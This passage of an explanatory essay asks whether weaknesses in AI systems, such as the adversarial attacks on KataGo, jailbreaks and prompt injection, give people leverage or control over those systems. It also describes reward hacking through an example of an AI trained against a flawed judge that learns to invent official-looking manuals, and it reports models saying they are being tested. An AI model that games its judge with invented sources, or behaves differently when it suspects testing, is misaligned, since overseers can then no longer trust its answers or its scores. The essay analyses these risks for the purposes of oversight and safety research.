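The author has the better argument about the word "superhuman", since Pelrine won without help during his games and adapted the attack to programs it wasn't designed for. But the critic's point matters more for leverage. Pelrine's preparation depended on a program that could practise against KataGo without limit. Most people facing a company's private AI system have no copy to practise on.

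The post's author also doubted that Carlsen had any flaw that a generally weak player could exploit, as the adversary exploited KataGo. Much of the hopeful argument depends on whether future AI will have flaws like KataGo's. In 2024 Gleave saw little prospect of fixing chatbot jailbreaks soon, because nobody could fix the equivalent problem in Go. Some newer models, such as Claude Fable 5, have proved much harder to jailbreak, though researchers still found a narrower weakness in it.

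Huan Zhang, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, told Scientific American that the Go results show that people don't fully understand the AI systems they build. Zhang considered this a more important lesson than the one the results might superficially suggest, that people will keep important advantages over AI for some time.

### From a weakness to control

A weakness gives people leverage only if several other conditions hold. Most of these hold for games and filters, but they might not for a more capable agent.

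| What people need | Go program | Spam filter | More capable agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated tries | As many games as they like | Test messages to their own accounts | Perhaps only a few before they lose access |
| Visible results | A win or a loss | The message arrives or it doesn't | Harmful actions may look normal |
| A target that stays the same | Same version until the next update | May change within an hour | May learn from every attempt |
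| Failures they can survive | A lost game | A blocked message | Possibly lasting harm |
| Control | None beyond winning | Delivery of a message | Only if the exploit stops or redirects the agent |

The waiting-time formula assumes that a person can keep trying for ever. Suppose instead that each failed attempt has a chance q of ending the search, because the person loses access, the agent learns to block the method, or the failure does serious harm. Let S be the chance of ever succeeding. The person either succeeds on the first try, with chance p, or fails without ending the search and is back at the start:

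S = p + (1 − p)(1 − q)S.

Solving for S gives

S = p/(p + q − pq).

Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to copy one of the later attacks on KataGo, so suppose each attempt has a 5% chance of success. If failures never end the search, he is certain to succeed eventually. The chance of success falls to 51% if one failure in 20 ends the search, to under 10% if half of failures do, and to 5% if he gets only one try.

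Results are also harder to interpret if a system behaves differently during tests. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute reported that newer Claude models more often said they were being tested.

A known exploit may not last long. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the website of the team that attacked KataGo, describes defending against any fixed attack as "quick and easy", although new attacks continued to succeed. Someone who saved an exploit for an emergency wouldn't know whether it still worked, and testing it could reveal it to the system's owner or to the AI itself.

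Even a reliable exploit may not give people the control they want. Journalists got a newsroom's shop agent to give away nearly all its stock, but that didn't help anyone get it to run the shop well. Wan found that ordinary objects could make driverless cars swerve as well as halt, and a swerve doesn't help someone who wants a car to stop. Prompt injection comes closer to control, because the attacker chooses what the agent does next.

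People can also recognise an error without being able to correct it. For example, Arbital notes that a company's share price often rises when it fires its chief executive. Many investors may have thought for years that keeping the executive was a mistake, but they couldn't profit from correcting it, so the executive stayed.

### Other people who can use the same weakness

Gleave and colleagues warn that criminals would have a strong incentive to exploit weaknesses in AI systems that run critical infrastructure or trade automatically. A blackmailer could stop such a system using the same weakness that lets the public stop it.

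The same problem came up on a small scale in San Francisco. The activists had a rule against stopping cars with passengers, but the windows were dark, and they once tried to put a cone on an occupied Waymo. Anyone who wanted to trap a passenger could have tried the same trick on purpose.

Repairing the weakness protects the passenger but also removes people's leverage over the system. One commenter in the Go debate noted that the researchers had found a way to detect and remove an exploitable weakness, then made this point with a joke: "We wouldn't want our Death Stars to have vulnerable exhaust ports." In *Star Wars*, rebels destroy the Death Star, a giant space station, by firing into an exhaust port.

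A deliberate stop control avoids much of this problem. Its owner can test it regularly and restrict who uses it, neither of which is possible with a secret flaw. The control may have flaws too, but keeping it doesn't require leaving the rest of the system vulnerable.

### AI systems that exploit their judges

Weaknesses can also undermine human oversight. People can't read millions of answers from an AI in training, so developers often have a second AI score them. Gleave and colleagues point out that if the second AI has a weakness, the first can score better by exploiting it than by doing its task. Researchers call this reward hacking.

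Suppose a company trains an AI to answer questions about boilers. The judge gives correct answers 6 points out of 10, but gives 9 to wrong answers that quote an official-looking manual, because it doesn't check whether the manual exists. Training makes high-scoring answers more common, so the AI will learn to invent manuals, even if it doesn't understand that it is deceiving anyone.

Fast adaptation can favour an AI in training over the people who depend on a judge to score its answers. The AI has almost all the conditions for fast adaptation that people may lack against a capable agent. It can make millions of attempts, each one gets a score, and the judge stays the same until somebody updates it. A bad answer carries very little penalty, and training directly rewards exploiting the judge. The adversary that beat KataGo learned under much the same conditions.

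People can correct the judge by labelling some of the invented manuals as false and training it again. If they do this often enough, the weakness may only mean that training needs more human checking. But this works only where people can recognise a bad answer. If the AI writes a program too long for anyone to check, people may have to rely on the judge's score, and they will then miss any errors the judge misses.

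### Who adapts faster now

AI is taking over more of the search for weaknesses, from the cyclic attack in Go to universal jailbreaks and software flaws.

Nobody seems to have measured whether people or AI systems now adapt faster in general. The contest run by Nasr and colleagues in 2025 comes closest, but it compared a crowd of people with a single run of an automated search, and AI has improved a lot since then.

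People can also use AI to find weaknesses, which makes the second premise more plausible. But they will then depend on that AI, which may have its own blind spots. It may also find exploits that people can't reliably copy, such as the gift attack in Go. A person could still decide when to use such an attack, but would need a machine to carry it out.

AI systems can also adapt to people's weaknesses. The strongest rock-paper-scissors bots beat most students by learning their habits, and phishing messages work better when AI tailors them to the recipient. A developer can retrain an AI system after it falls for a trick, but warning millions of people about a new kind of phishing message takes longer and won't reach all of them.

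Access to a system may matter more than whether a person or a machine is searching it for weaknesses. Whoever can run the most searches against an exact copy has the best chance of finding them first. When a company keeps a model private, the company usually has this advantage. Its customers and anyone else the model affects have to learn from the behavior they can observe.
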